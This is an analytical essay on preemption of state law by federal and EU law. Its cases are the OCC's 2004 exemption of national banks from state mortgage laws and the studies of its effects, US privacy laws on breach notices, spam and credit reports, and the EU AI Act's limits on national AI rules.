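The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. National City, a bank that owned the subprime lender First Franklin, asked the OCC whether it had to follow Georgia's law. In August 2003 the OCC said no, and five months later it gave every national bank a similar exemption from most state mortgage rules.

The OCC's preemption rule took effect on 12 February 2004. In a bulletin to its examiners, the OCC (2004) explained that state laws would not apply if they "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's federal powers. The word "condition" made this test very broad, because any limit on prepayment penalties puts a condition on lending. National banks still had to follow state laws such as ordinary contract law, which the OCC's *Preemption Final Rule Questions and Answers* (2004) describes as legal infrastructure.

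The OCC adopted two standards of its own. National banks could not base loans mainly on the foreclosure value of the collateral, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. They also could not engage in unfair or deceptive practices (Federal Register, 2004). These were general principles, whereas the state laws banned particular loan terms. The OCC could also issue guidelines and examine banks, but Ding and colleagues describe this supervision as less strict than state law and harder for outsiders to see.

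The OCC made the exemption for the sake of uniformity. When it announced the rules, the OCC (2004) said they would help national banks plan with predictability and operate efficiently.

### *Watters v. Wachovia*

National banks often made mortgages through separate companies they owned, and the OCC exempted those too. Wachovia Mortgage had registered with Michigan as a lender. After Wachovia Bank took ownership of it in 2003, the company gave up its registration and said the state no longer had authority over it. Linda Watters, Michigan's regulator, replied that the company could not lend there without registering.

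In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the bank. The majority reasoned that a bank may use a subsidiary to exercise its federal power to lend, so states may not burden the subsidiary more than they could burden the bank. The dissenters objected that the subsidiary was an ordinary state-chartered company, which Congress had never exempted from state law.

Michigan could therefore no longer license the company, require annual reports from it or investigate complaints about it. The decision came in April 2007, when the subprime market was already collapsing, so it can't have caused much of the bad lending. It mostly confirmed an exemption that banks had been using for three years.

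### Two lenders in one state

In 2005, a national bank could refinance a New Jersey homeowner's mortgage without following the state's mortgage law, but an independent mortgage company (a lender that takes no deposits) had to comply. Both faced the same local economy and house prices. If the bank's loans worsened more after 2004 than the independent company's did, the exemption is a likely reason.

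Ding and colleagues made this comparison with about 1.07 million mortgages from 2002 to 2006. These were 30-year loans that lenders had sold to investors, mostly made to riskier borrowers. The researchers measured whether borrowers fell at least 90 days behind at any point from December 2006 to December 2008, and 23% did. They sorted the loans into four groups by whether the lender was a national bank or an independent company and whether the state had a strong law. They adjusted for credit scores, loan size relative to home value, unemployment and changes in house prices.

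Before the exemption, the odds of default on national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, they were only 21% lower, a relative increase of 20%. The independent companies' odds, measured against the same baseline, barely changed, so Ding and colleagues attribute the whole 20% to the exemption.

The table gives the result for each kind of loan.

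| Kind of loan | Share of sample | Change in odds of default, 2004 loans | Change in odds of default, 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 31% | +1% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 38% | −23% | −31% |

The clear increase was confined to about a sixth of the loans and was modest even there. About 8.7% of national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans from 2005 and 2006 defaulted in the states with strong laws. Without a 20% increase in the odds of default, the figure would have been about 7.4%.

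Ding and colleagues point out that most state laws were stricter on refinancing than on home purchases, so exempting banks from them should have mattered less for purchases. That explains an effect near zero but not a fall of 31%. The fall occurred almost entirely because adjustable-rate purchase loans from independent companies, the comparison group, got much worse in these states, while national banks' relative performance hardly changed. The method assumes that any change among independent companies reflects market conditions that affected national banks equally. The purchase results make that assumption doubtful. If it also fails for refinancing, the refinancing estimates could be too high or too low.

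Lenders could also change groups. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the exemption, and national banks bought independent companies. If a reckless lender becomes a national bank or is bought by one, national banks' default rate rises even though the country has no more bad loans than before.

The sample also leaves out loans that lenders kept on their own books and any loan that ended before December 2006, and nearly a quarter of its loans were in California. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), finds the most robust increase in adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report found almost none. Both versions find that the exemption made some refinancing loans riskier, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

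### Riskier terms, and competitors who copied them

The evidence about loan terms is stronger than the evidence about defaults, partly because lenders set the terms directly. Before the exemption, 11% of national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans in states with strong laws had at least one risky feature, such as a prepayment penalty or a balloon payment. In 2005 and 2006, 29% did. Such loans became more common everywhere, but Ding and colleagues found that national banks' odds of making one rose by 27% after allowing for the trend among independent companies. The increase for adjustable-rate refinancing was 21%. These comparisons don't adjust for differences between borrowers.

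*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) studies the same exemption by comparing national banks both with lenders that the OCC did not regulate and with lenders in states without predatory-lending laws. National banks made more loans with prepayment penalties and negative amortisation than either group. The increase was larger at banks that had been performing poorly, which suggests that weak banks used the exemption to seek business. The journal version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, compares national banks in states with these laws to national banks elsewhere, and again finds more prepayment penalties.

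The exemption also affected lenders it didn't cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors began using riskier terms too. A later draft of *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Kermani and Korgaonkar 2015) notes that they did so only as far as state law allowed. Independent companies could therefore make riskier loans even in a state that still enforced its law against them.

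This creates a problem for the study of defaults. If the exemption also made independent companies' loans riskier, subtracting the change in defaults on those loans removes part of the effect Ding and colleagues wanted to measure. Their near-zero result for adjustable-rate refinancing might therefore be an underestimate.

### Did the state laws reduce credit?

State laws hurt borrowers if they kept them from getting loans they could have repaid. After North Carolina passed its 1999 law, subprime lending by independent companies fell relative to other states, while subprime lending by banks held steady. Ding and colleagues cite this finding from a 2004 study by Harvey and Nigro, along with later work showing that restrictive laws can reduce subprime lending. That later work also suggests that a law covering more loans may have the opposite effect by making borrowers more comfortable applying.

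In *Federal Preemption Favors Predatory Lending* (2007), the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigned for the state laws, found that interest rates on fixed-rate mortgages were lower in 19 states with reforms and not significantly different in eight others. These rates cover only the loans people got, so they don't show how many applicants lenders turned away.

Whether less credit was harmful depends on which loans disappeared, and few studies could determine that. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) treated the exemption as a source of extra lending and used it to study how credit affects house prices and the wider economy. If more credit helped inflate prices that later crashed, some of the lending that state laws prevented would have harmed people besides the borrower.

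### Lost protection and lost information

State officials had identified abusive mortgages well before the crisis. In 2002 state attorneys general settled with Household International for up to $484 million over claims that it had misled borrowers about fees and interest rates. In 2006 Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million to settle similar claims from 49 states. State attorneys general and bank supervisors had also objected to the OCC's exemption when the agency proposed it.

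These warnings were about harm to borrowers, and few officials at any level of government foresaw a financial collapse. After the collapse, Illinois Attorney General Lisa Madigan told the official inquiry into the crisis that the OCC had been "particularly zealous in its efforts to thwart state authority", according to The Regulatory Review.

The exemption clearly weakened protection for borrowers, but its effect on information is harder to judge. The OCC issued a second rule the same day, claiming sole authority to oversee national banks except where federal law provided otherwise (Congressional Research Service). In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records because public data showed that they made high-interest loans to black and Hispanic borrowers more often than to white ones. The OCC and a banking trade group sued and stopped the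 inquiry. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* that states could sue national banks to enforce valid state laws, but could not demand records from them on their own authority.

States could still hear complaints from borrowers, read public lending data and examine independent companies, so they lost some but not all of the sources in the earlier detection model. The OCC had full access to national banks' books. By 2004 legislators in many states also knew which loan terms tended to ruin borrowers, and had passed laws based on that knowledge. The main failure was that federal regulators didn't act on it.

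According to the Senate committee report on the later reform law, quoted in The Regulatory Review, federal officials can learn from state consumer laws, which also give them a "reason to adjust standards over time". The second benefit mattered more in this case. A strict state law that applies to national banks gives their regulator a reason to respond, and exempting the banks removed that reason.

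The exemption also unintentionally helped researchers. Because the OCC could not exempt every lender, they could compare exempt and non-exempt lenders in the same states. But their first careful results came in 2010, six years after the exemption and two years after the crash, too late to be much use as an early warning.

### How much of the crisis it explains

Many of the most notorious subprime lenders, including New Century and Ameriquest, were independent companies that remained subject to state law. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, national banks' share of subprime lending in states with stricter laws rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007. Other lenders still made four-fifths of the loans in 2007.

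Some of those other lenders were also exempt from state lending laws. Washington Mutual and IndyMac were federal thrifts (savings institutions), which a different federal agency had exempted in 1996. Ding and colleagues report that exempt lenders of all kinds made 16% of high-cost loans in states with strong laws in 2004 and 46% in 2007. No study of the 2004 rule measures the effect of the 1996 exemption.

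State laws also had limits where they applied. In the states with strong laws, 29% of the adjustable-rate refinancing loans that independent companies made in 2005 and 2006 defaulted, compared with 18% of those made by national banks. This doesn't show that the laws were useless, because independent companies tended to make riskier loans. But keeping national banks under these laws would not have prevented the crisis. In states without strong laws, where the exemption changed almost nothing, 22% of national banks' loans of this kind defaulted.

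The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, argues that deregulation was not to blame for the crisis and that government policies had distorted borrowers' and lenders' decisions. National Mortgage News' *Billions at stake as Supreme Court mulls interest on escrow* reports that Congress concluded the OCC's preemption had contributed to the subprime collapse by leaving a regulatory vacuum. The studies support a weaker version of Congress's view, that preemption made some loans riskier but the market would have collapsed anyway when house prices fell.

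### How Congress narrowed preemption

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a state consumer-finance law now yields to federal law if it discriminates against national banks, if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or if another federal statute displaces it. The interference test comes from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that stopped national banks from selling insurance in small towns even though Congress had allowed it. Under the 2004 rule, a state limit on prepayment penalties was preempted because it placed a condition on a bank's lending. To preempt that limit under the interference test, a court would have to find that it interferes significantly with the bank's powers.

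The OCC must also decide case by case and have substantial evidence for its conclusion. The act states that federal banking law does not occupy the field. Congress also reversed the result in *Watters*, so being owned by a national bank no longer exempts a mortgage company from state law.

Congress drew on what the states had learned when it wrote new federal mortgage rules in the same act. Many states already restricted most of the loan terms that it restricted, and lenders nationwide now have to check that borrowers can repay. Congress adopted these rules 11 years after North Carolina's law, and only after the 2008 crisis had changed the politics.

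### *Cantero* and the OCC since 2024

The current dispute is about escrow accounts, which hold money that homeowners pay in advance for property tax and insurance. New York makes banks pay at least 2% interest on this money. Bank of America refused, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour, holding that states can't control how a national bank uses its powers, however slight the burden.

In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Dodd-Frank had written the *Barnett* standard into law, so courts have to ask how much a state law interferes (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The justices told courts to judge this by comparing the state law with those in the Court's earlier cases, but did not say whether New York's law survives. Appeals courts have since disagreed, with two upholding similar laws in Rhode Island and California in 2025 and the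 court in the New York case again ruling for the bank in May 2026.

The OCC has meanwhile become more aggressive about preemption. In 2025 its acting head, Rodney Hood, told state bank supervisors that the existing preemption rules were sound and would not change. By November his successor, Jonathan Gould, was considering new ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Gould says OCC will take steps to promote federal preemption* (2025). OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026), issued in May, declares that federal law overrides New York's escrow law and thirteen others. The agency has also moved to block an Illinois limit on card fees, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould vows to defend preemption 'as appropriate'* (2026).

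Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* that critics think the OCC is reviving the approach Congress curtailed after the crisis. Dugan (2026), who ran the OCC from 2005 to 2010, sees the states as the aggressors in *The national bank charter is under assault across the country*. He warns that if states win these cases, the system of parallel state and federal banking could begin to crumble.

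Ten states sued in August to overturn the escrow determination, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration’s Lawless Handout to Big Banks* (2026). In October the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration for its views on whether to take up the question again, Law360 reported in *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*.

The best evidence for the OCC's policy comes from Iowa, which used to require interest on escrow accounts and then repealed the requirement. A study that one commenter sent to the OCC found that lenders had recovered most of the interest through higher fees, and all of it or more from lower-income borrowers. After the repeal, fees fell substantially compared with those in similar states. If the study is right, laws like New York's may do homeowners little good. But the OCC said it had not relied on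 any studies or data, because it regards preemption as a question of law.

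## Privacy law: breach notices, spam and credit reports

Congress has regulated personal data one subject at a time, and it has treated state law differently on each.

| Subject | What Congress did about state law |
|---|---|
| Notices of data breaches | Left it in force for most businesses |
| Junk email | Enacted a ceiling in 2003, except for laws against deception |
| Credit reports | Enacted a ceiling on some matters in 1996, with a sunset in 2004 |
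| Medical records | Enacted a floor |

### Fifty breach-notice laws

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring businesses to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, later said it passed partly because of a spelling error, a page-three news story and an unrelated concern with digital signatures.

Few people outside California noticed the law until early 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. The company first wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required a notice. Those notices alerted officials elsewhere, who demanded the same for their own residents, and ChoicePoint eventually notified about 163,000 people.

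Other states then copied California quickly.

| Year the law took effect | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 |
| 2006 | 19 |
| 2007 | 8 |
| 2008 | 6 |
| 2009 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2018 | 5 |

A company's duties depend on where its customers live, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's data must follow California's law. National companies have had to track dozens of slightly different statutes. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a single standard, but Congress has not passed one.

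### What the staggered start revealed

Suppose two states each have 80 complaints of identity theft per 100,000 people. A breach notice law takes effect in the first state, and a year later that state has 84 complaints per 100,000, while the second, which has no law yet, has 90. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law prevented 6 complaints per 100,000. But if both states' laws had taken effect on the same day and complaints had risen to 84 in both, nobody could tell whether the laws had limited the increase or had no effect.

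In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison across the country, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. In an earlier draft, which put the figure at 5.7%, they describe adjusting for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes over time, and factors such as unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

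The comparison would mislead if states had passed their laws because identity theft was getting worse there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with high rates had acted sooner. Bills took between two and thirty months to go from introduction to taking effect, partly because legislative calendars differ so much. This uneven timing is a nuisance for companies, but it makes it much easier for statisticians to estimate the laws' effect.

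The estimate is still uncertain. The draft's margin of error ran from 1.7% to 9.8%, and the effect was smaller and only marginally significant when the researchers measured complaints per person. The complaints they counted include identity theft of every kind, although they describe the result as a fall in theft caused by breaches. If breaches cause 35% of thefts, the highest figure they cite, a 6.1% fall in the total would require breach-related theft to fall by about 17%. Letters to victims seem unlikely to achieve that alone, since 44% of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored them. Better security at the companies would have to account for much of the fall.

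Later researchers disagree about whether security improved. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies subject to the laws had significantly fewer breaches and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Both studies relied on the laws' staggered start dates. Breaches are hard to count because a law that forces companies to disclose them raises the recorded number even if the true number falls.

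Kesari (2024) compared the laws' requirements as well as their start dates. The method matches each state with a weighted average of other states that had similar trends before its law took effect. According to the article's abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces, requiring companies to also notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while over-broad reporting requirements raised them by about 4%. Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, but they combined several provisions into a single measure of strictness.

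Kesari's result is close to what Justice Brandeis had in mind when he described states as laboratories. It would have been impossible to obtain if a federal law in 2005 had set the same wording and start date for every state.

However, legislatures hardly used this knowledge when they passed their laws. At least 45 states had acted before the 2011 article appeared, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, acted six years before Kesari's article. Legislatures were copying a popular idea after an embarrassing scandal. The evidence can still help them, because any state can now amend its law to require notice to a regulator. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress could make that change.

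### The spam rule that never started

California began regulating junk email in 1998. FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* explains that senders had to label their advertisements and let recipients opt out. In September 2003 the state replaced this with SB 186, an opt-in rule due to take effect on 1 January 2004. It prohibited advertisers from emailing Californians without their consent, unless they were existing customers. Recipients could sue, according to RCFP's *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003).

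Marketers had coped with earlier state laws by labelling their messages, but SB 186 made labelling useless. Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003) recounts that marketers lobbied Congress to override the law before it took effect. President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it took effect on the day SB 186 would have.

The federal act lets a company email anyone until that person opts out, and the company then has ten business days to stop. It must also use honest headers and subject lines and include a postal address. The preemption clause in the U.S. Code is narrow, covering only state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email and sparing rules against falsity or deception, but it still covered SB 186, which was directly about commercial email. More than 35 states already had anti-spam laws, according to Dorsey's *New Federal Antispam Law* (2004), and many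 of them had let consumers sue. Under the federal act, only government agencies and internet providers can sue.

Congress had a better case for uniformity on spam than it would have had on breach notices. A company that loses customer records often knows where its customers live, but an email address doesn't reveal the recipient's state. U.S. Congress' *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003) cited this difficulty and found that the differing state laws "do not appear to have been successful". SB 186 had not yet taken effect, so that finding could not apply to it.

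The federal act seems to have worked on companies that were willing to obey it. For the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), staff tested 100 leading online retailers and found that all offered an opt-out and 89% honoured it. The report gives less detail on how many did so before 2004, so it is hard to know how much the act contributed.

The CAN-SPAM Act did much less about other senders. In *CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2009) analysed about two million junk emails collected through bait addresses from 1998 to 2008. The act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on the share sent from the United States. Senders' compliance did not improve on two of its requirements and fell on a third. In a later analysis of 5.5 million messages (LSE, 2015), Kigerl again saw no obvious change when the act began but found signs that prosecutions and fines had some deterrent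 effect.

The FTC's report is more positive, partly because it covers the spam that reached people's inboxes. AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. But the FTC attributes much of the improvement to better filters, which don't block spam sent to a bait address.

CAN-SPAM also took effect everywhere on the same day, so within the country Kigerl could only compare the months before with the months after, a limit that Romanosky and colleagues didn't face. Filters were improving during those years, and criminals were learning to send spam from other people's infected computers. If the act reduced spam by 5% while infected computers raised it by 50%, a monthly count would show only a large increase.

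SB 186 never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have achieved. It might have done little, since fraudsters who ignored the federal act would probably have ignored California's too. But lawsuits by recipients might have reached some senders that government agencies had no time to pursue. Even if Congress had left the law alone, its effects would have been hard to measure, because marketers unable to identify Californians might have followed it nationwide. Europe and Australia tried the same idea, adopting consent rules at about the same time, but enforced them very differently.

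### Credit reports and the 2004 deadline

Another federal deadline fell on 1 January 2004. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had generally let states give consumers more protection. In 1996 Congress imposed new duties on credit bureaus and on the lenders that supply them with information. In return it barred new state rules on several matters, including how quickly a bureau must investigate a disputed entry and how companies share customers' data with their affiliates. It exempted a few existing state laws.

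The bar was temporary, and from 2004 a state could pass a stricter law on these matters as long as the law said explicitly that it was meant to supplement the federal act.

Meanwhile, states kept passing laws on subjects the bar did not cover. Colorado, Massachusetts, Vermont and several others entitled their residents to a free credit report every year. California let people see the credit scores that mortgage lenders used, place fraud alerts on their credit files and freeze those files so that thieves could not open accounts. It also required shops to shorten card numbers on receipts.

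As the deadline approached, banks and credit bureaus wanted Congress to make the bar permanent. It would expire if Congress did nothing, so they had to offer something in return. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, removed the expiry date and gave the whole country free yearly credit reports, access to credit scores, fraud alerts and shortened card numbers.

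Congress had little evidence that these measures reduced identity theft, but it knew that credit bureaus had provided free reports in several states and stayed in business. This showed that the industry could comply, much as California's experience had shown federal officials that exhaust controls were feasible.

The sunset therefore made Congress look again at what states had done. The 2003 act ended that pressure, and no date has since required Congress to reconsider the matters it closed to the states. A federal appeals court later narrowed a California law that let customers limit data-sharing between affiliated companies. States continued to lead on matters that Congress left open. Nearly all of them passed credit-freeze laws before 2018, when Congress made freezes free nationwide and displaced the state laws.

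The 2003 act also produced some knowledge by ordering the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. In 2012 the agency found that about one in five consumers had an error that a bureau corrected after a complaint. No state had the access or the budget for a study on that scale.

Free credit reports also became available in stages, region by region, between December 2004 and September 2005, starting in the West. This was meant to spread out demand, but it also staggered a federal rule much as state legislatures had staggered the breach laws. Romanosky and colleagues included the free reports in their analysis as a possible influence on identity theft. In one version of the analysis, complaints rose by about 1.9 per 100,000 people in each half-year once reports were free, perhaps because people who read them discovered thefts they hadn't known about. In another version, the effect was not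 clear. A national law can start at different times in different places, as this one did, but nine months is a short period in which to measure its effects.

### What states added to health privacy

The federal health privacy rules, which most hospitals and insurers have had to follow since 2003, set a floor.

States have gone beyond that floor mainly to reach people and companies that the federal rules leave out. California lets patients sue over leaked records, which the federal rules don't allow. Texas applies its medical privacy law to many businesses outside the federal definition of a health organisation. In 2023 Washington passed a law on health data that apps and websites collect. Congress could hardly have foreseen such data when it passed the underlying statute in 1996, and a broad ceiling on health privacy might have prevented Washington from responding.

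The federal floor does create work for hospitals that operate in several states. They have to compare federal and state law one provision at a time to see which is stricter, and the answer can differ from one kind of record to another.

### The general privacy law that never passed

None of these federal statutes covers most of the information that shops, apps and data brokers have about people. The FTC asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000, and President Obama proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights in 2012, but Congress enacted neither. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and preemption then became one of the main obstacles to a federal law.

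A House committee approved a bipartisan privacy bill in 2022 by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would give her state's residents less protection than they already had, and the House never voted on it. The leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees tried again in 2024. Nexstar (2026) reports that House Republican leaders resisted that attempt, and describes state preemption as the issue on which lawmakers have largely disagreed.

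In 2026 House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act without Democrats. The bill came out of a working group that Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). It would preempt comprehensive state privacy laws, of which there were 22 by June, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). A separate proposal would rewrite the 1999 financial privacy law. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) calls it a "consequential bargain" for banks, with stronger consumer rights over financial data.

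The SECURE Data Act's sponsors present it as a product of state experience. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) confirms that it mainly follows the framework most state privacy laws share. CAGW's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) approvingly quotes Gus Bilirakis, who chaired the June hearing on the bill, as saying it takes the states' "best ideas". Before the bill's release, PYMNTS cited a report that the draft closely followed Kentucky's statute, which does not let consumers sue.

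Kentucky's privacy law took effect only in January 2026, so the federal privacy bill's drafters can't have learned much from its results. Like the federal AI draft that borrowed from California's SB 53, the bill shows Congress learning which wording can pass.

The bill also moved the parties further apart. Kerry (2026) writes in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy* that the bill's broad preemption departs significantly from earlier bipartisan attempts. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said his Republican colleagues had "lost the plot", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection also opposed the bill, warning that a federal ceiling would limit the state legislature's ability to deal with new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi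 OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state from enacting* (2026).

### Did the states block a national law?

Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the AI moratorium at a House hearing in May 2025, which IAPP covered. He said states felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had stood in the way of a federal privacy law. He wanted to bar state AI laws before the same thing happened with AI. Democrats at the hearing replied that states act only when Congress doesn't.

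Pelosi's objection in 2022 supports Obernolte's argument. Once Californians had rights under state law, their representatives had a reason to oppose a weaker federal law, and every new state law gives more members of Congress a similar reason.

But state laws can't explain why Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law in the eighteen years before 2018, when no state had a comprehensive statute. The resistance in 2024 came from the House leadership of the party that most wanted preemption. State laws probably also gave Congress a reason to try harder, because companies that had to follow several of them began asking for a federal standard. Marketers had reacted to California's spam law in the same way, and Congress, which could offer them a federal limit on how strict state rules could be, acted within three months.

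The Democrats' account is closer to the facts, though states were not the only source of protection. The FTC can act against companies that deceive people about their data, and federal laws cover some subjects, including credit and health. But Americans depend on their states for general rights to see, correct or delete personal data, and 28 states had no comprehensive privacy law in June 2026. People in those states have gone without these rights while Congress argued about whether Californians could keep stronger ones. A federal floor would have helped them without weakening Californians' rights, but it would not have given companies the uniformity that many of them wanted from a federal law.

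Moratoriums don't remove this disagreement. If Congress had banned state privacy laws in 2000 while it worked on a national standard, Californians would have had no state privacy law to defend in 2022, but the drafters of the 2026 bill would also have had no state laws to take its text from. Companies satisfied with the ban would have had less reason to ask for a federal law.

The SECURE Data Act did not advance past the June hearing before the midterm elections. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects the election result to prevent Republicans from passing preemption for at least two years, and thinks states will probably pass more privacy laws.

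## How the EU AI Act limits national rules

American states wrote AI laws first, and Congress is still debating whether to displace them. In the European Union, the EU-wide law came first. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, some member states had considered rules of their own, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2024). *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts the EU's approach to AI with data protection, where Germany and others began with national laws and the EU followed in 1995 with a directive that each country could carry out differently. The stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied only from 2018. The AI Act's drafters had almost no national practice to draw on, compared with decades of it for the GDPR's drafters.

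### A law for the single market

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the Union replace differing national laws so that the single market works. A ceiling fits that purpose better than a floor, because if Italy could refuse a program for ranking job applicants that met every EU requirement, the seller could not sell it across the whole EU.

An introductory clause of the Act states the aim of preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) add that the EU's Court of Justice doesn't allow laws based on Article 114 to set a general minimum that member states may exceed. They cite another scholar who calls this case law "a mess".

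Article 114 lets a country ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that country. California could cite its smog when it sought car waivers, but few AI harms would qualify under Article 114 because a chatbot behaves much the same in Rome as in Paris.

### Few duties, but a ceiling over everything

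The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit, and it makes companies disclose chatbots and deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate duties. The Act places almost no requirements on most other AI.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the 2021 draft would nevertheless stop countries from regulating that other AI. They reasoned that an EU law displaces national law across its whole subject, and that the draft defined its subject as all AI systems, although most of its duties applied only to high-risk ones. So a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI products sold there would need the Commission's approval, even though the Act sets no such limit.

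The final Act counts software that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, but not software that prices car insurance. Suppose, for example, that a country finds that car insurers' software overcharges people in poor neighbourhoods. On this argument, the country could not make developers test the software for bias before selling it there, and no EU rule would require the test either. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this drop from some rules to practically none a "cliff edge".

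They were less sure about national rules on how people use AI, because earlier EU product laws had put no duties on users. France, for example, requires public bodies to be open about the algorithms behind their decisions, and it was unclear whether that requirement could stay in force. Even if countries kept the power to regulate use, companies could challenge their rules in court as barriers to trade.

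*Legal imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, reaches much the same conclusion about the final law. It describes the Act as occupying almost the entire policy space while regulating only a fraction of it, so that its deregulatory effect "far outstrips" what it adds.

One reply is that the final definition of AI is narrower than the draft's and leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. The German parliament's research service, in *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), also points out that the Act doesn't regulate AI exhaustively. Data protection and medical-device law still apply, and the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. These protections help the insurance customer more than the national legislature, because they are mostly EU law too.

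Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, argues that countries do keep some power. On this view, EU law does not cover a public authority's decision not to use AI, or to study AI's effects on people's rights more deeply than the Act requires. A city could then refuse a welfare-fraud program that meets every EU requirement, and the seller could not challenge the refusal as a trade barrier. But the argument covers only governments' own use of AI.

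For products on sale, the broad reading of the ceiling seems stronger, because the final Act still refers to common rules for selling and using "AI systems" in general. Whether that reading also holds for the use of AI systems is open until the Court of Justice decides.

### What countries may still do

The Act authorises national rules on several subjects.

| What a country may do | Article | Main limit |
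|---|---|---|
| Protect workers more strictly when employers use AI | 2(11) | No extra requirements for the product itself |
| Restrict live facial recognition further | 5(5) | Must respect other EU law |
| Restrict facial recognition on recorded footage | 26(10) | Must respect other EU law |
| Run regulatory sandboxes | 57 | The Commission sets common principles |
| Choose its supervising authorities | 70 | They must be impartial |
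| Set penalties | 99 | Within the Act's maximum fines |

The limit on worker protection comes from the European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024), a set of answers to the German parliament. Germany could require a manager to approve every dismissal that software recommends, but it could not require the software to pass a German test before anyone sells it.

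The Act's rules on facial recognition leave the most room for comparing national policies. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions that apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. Researchers could compare countries that allow the exceptions with countries that keep the full ban, if police forces publish how often they use the technology.

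In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each EU country must have at least one, either its own or one shared with other countries, and the Commission expects to use the results when it revises the EU's rules. Sandboxes can show whether companies are able to comply with a rule. They are less useful for testing whether a stricter rule would protect people better, because every sandbox works under the same Act.

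### Italy's AI law

Italy's Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025, and Baker Botts' *Italy's AI law* calls it the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. Member states must show the Commission many draft rules on products and online services before adopting them. In its opinion on Italy's draft, the Commission asked for more consistency with the AI Act and more openness to the use of AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*. The final law accordingly says that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act.

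Much of what remains concerns people's behaviour. The law makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, requires professionals to tell clients when they use AI, and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. The age limit has support in the GDPR, which lets each country choose the age at which children can consent to online services using their data.

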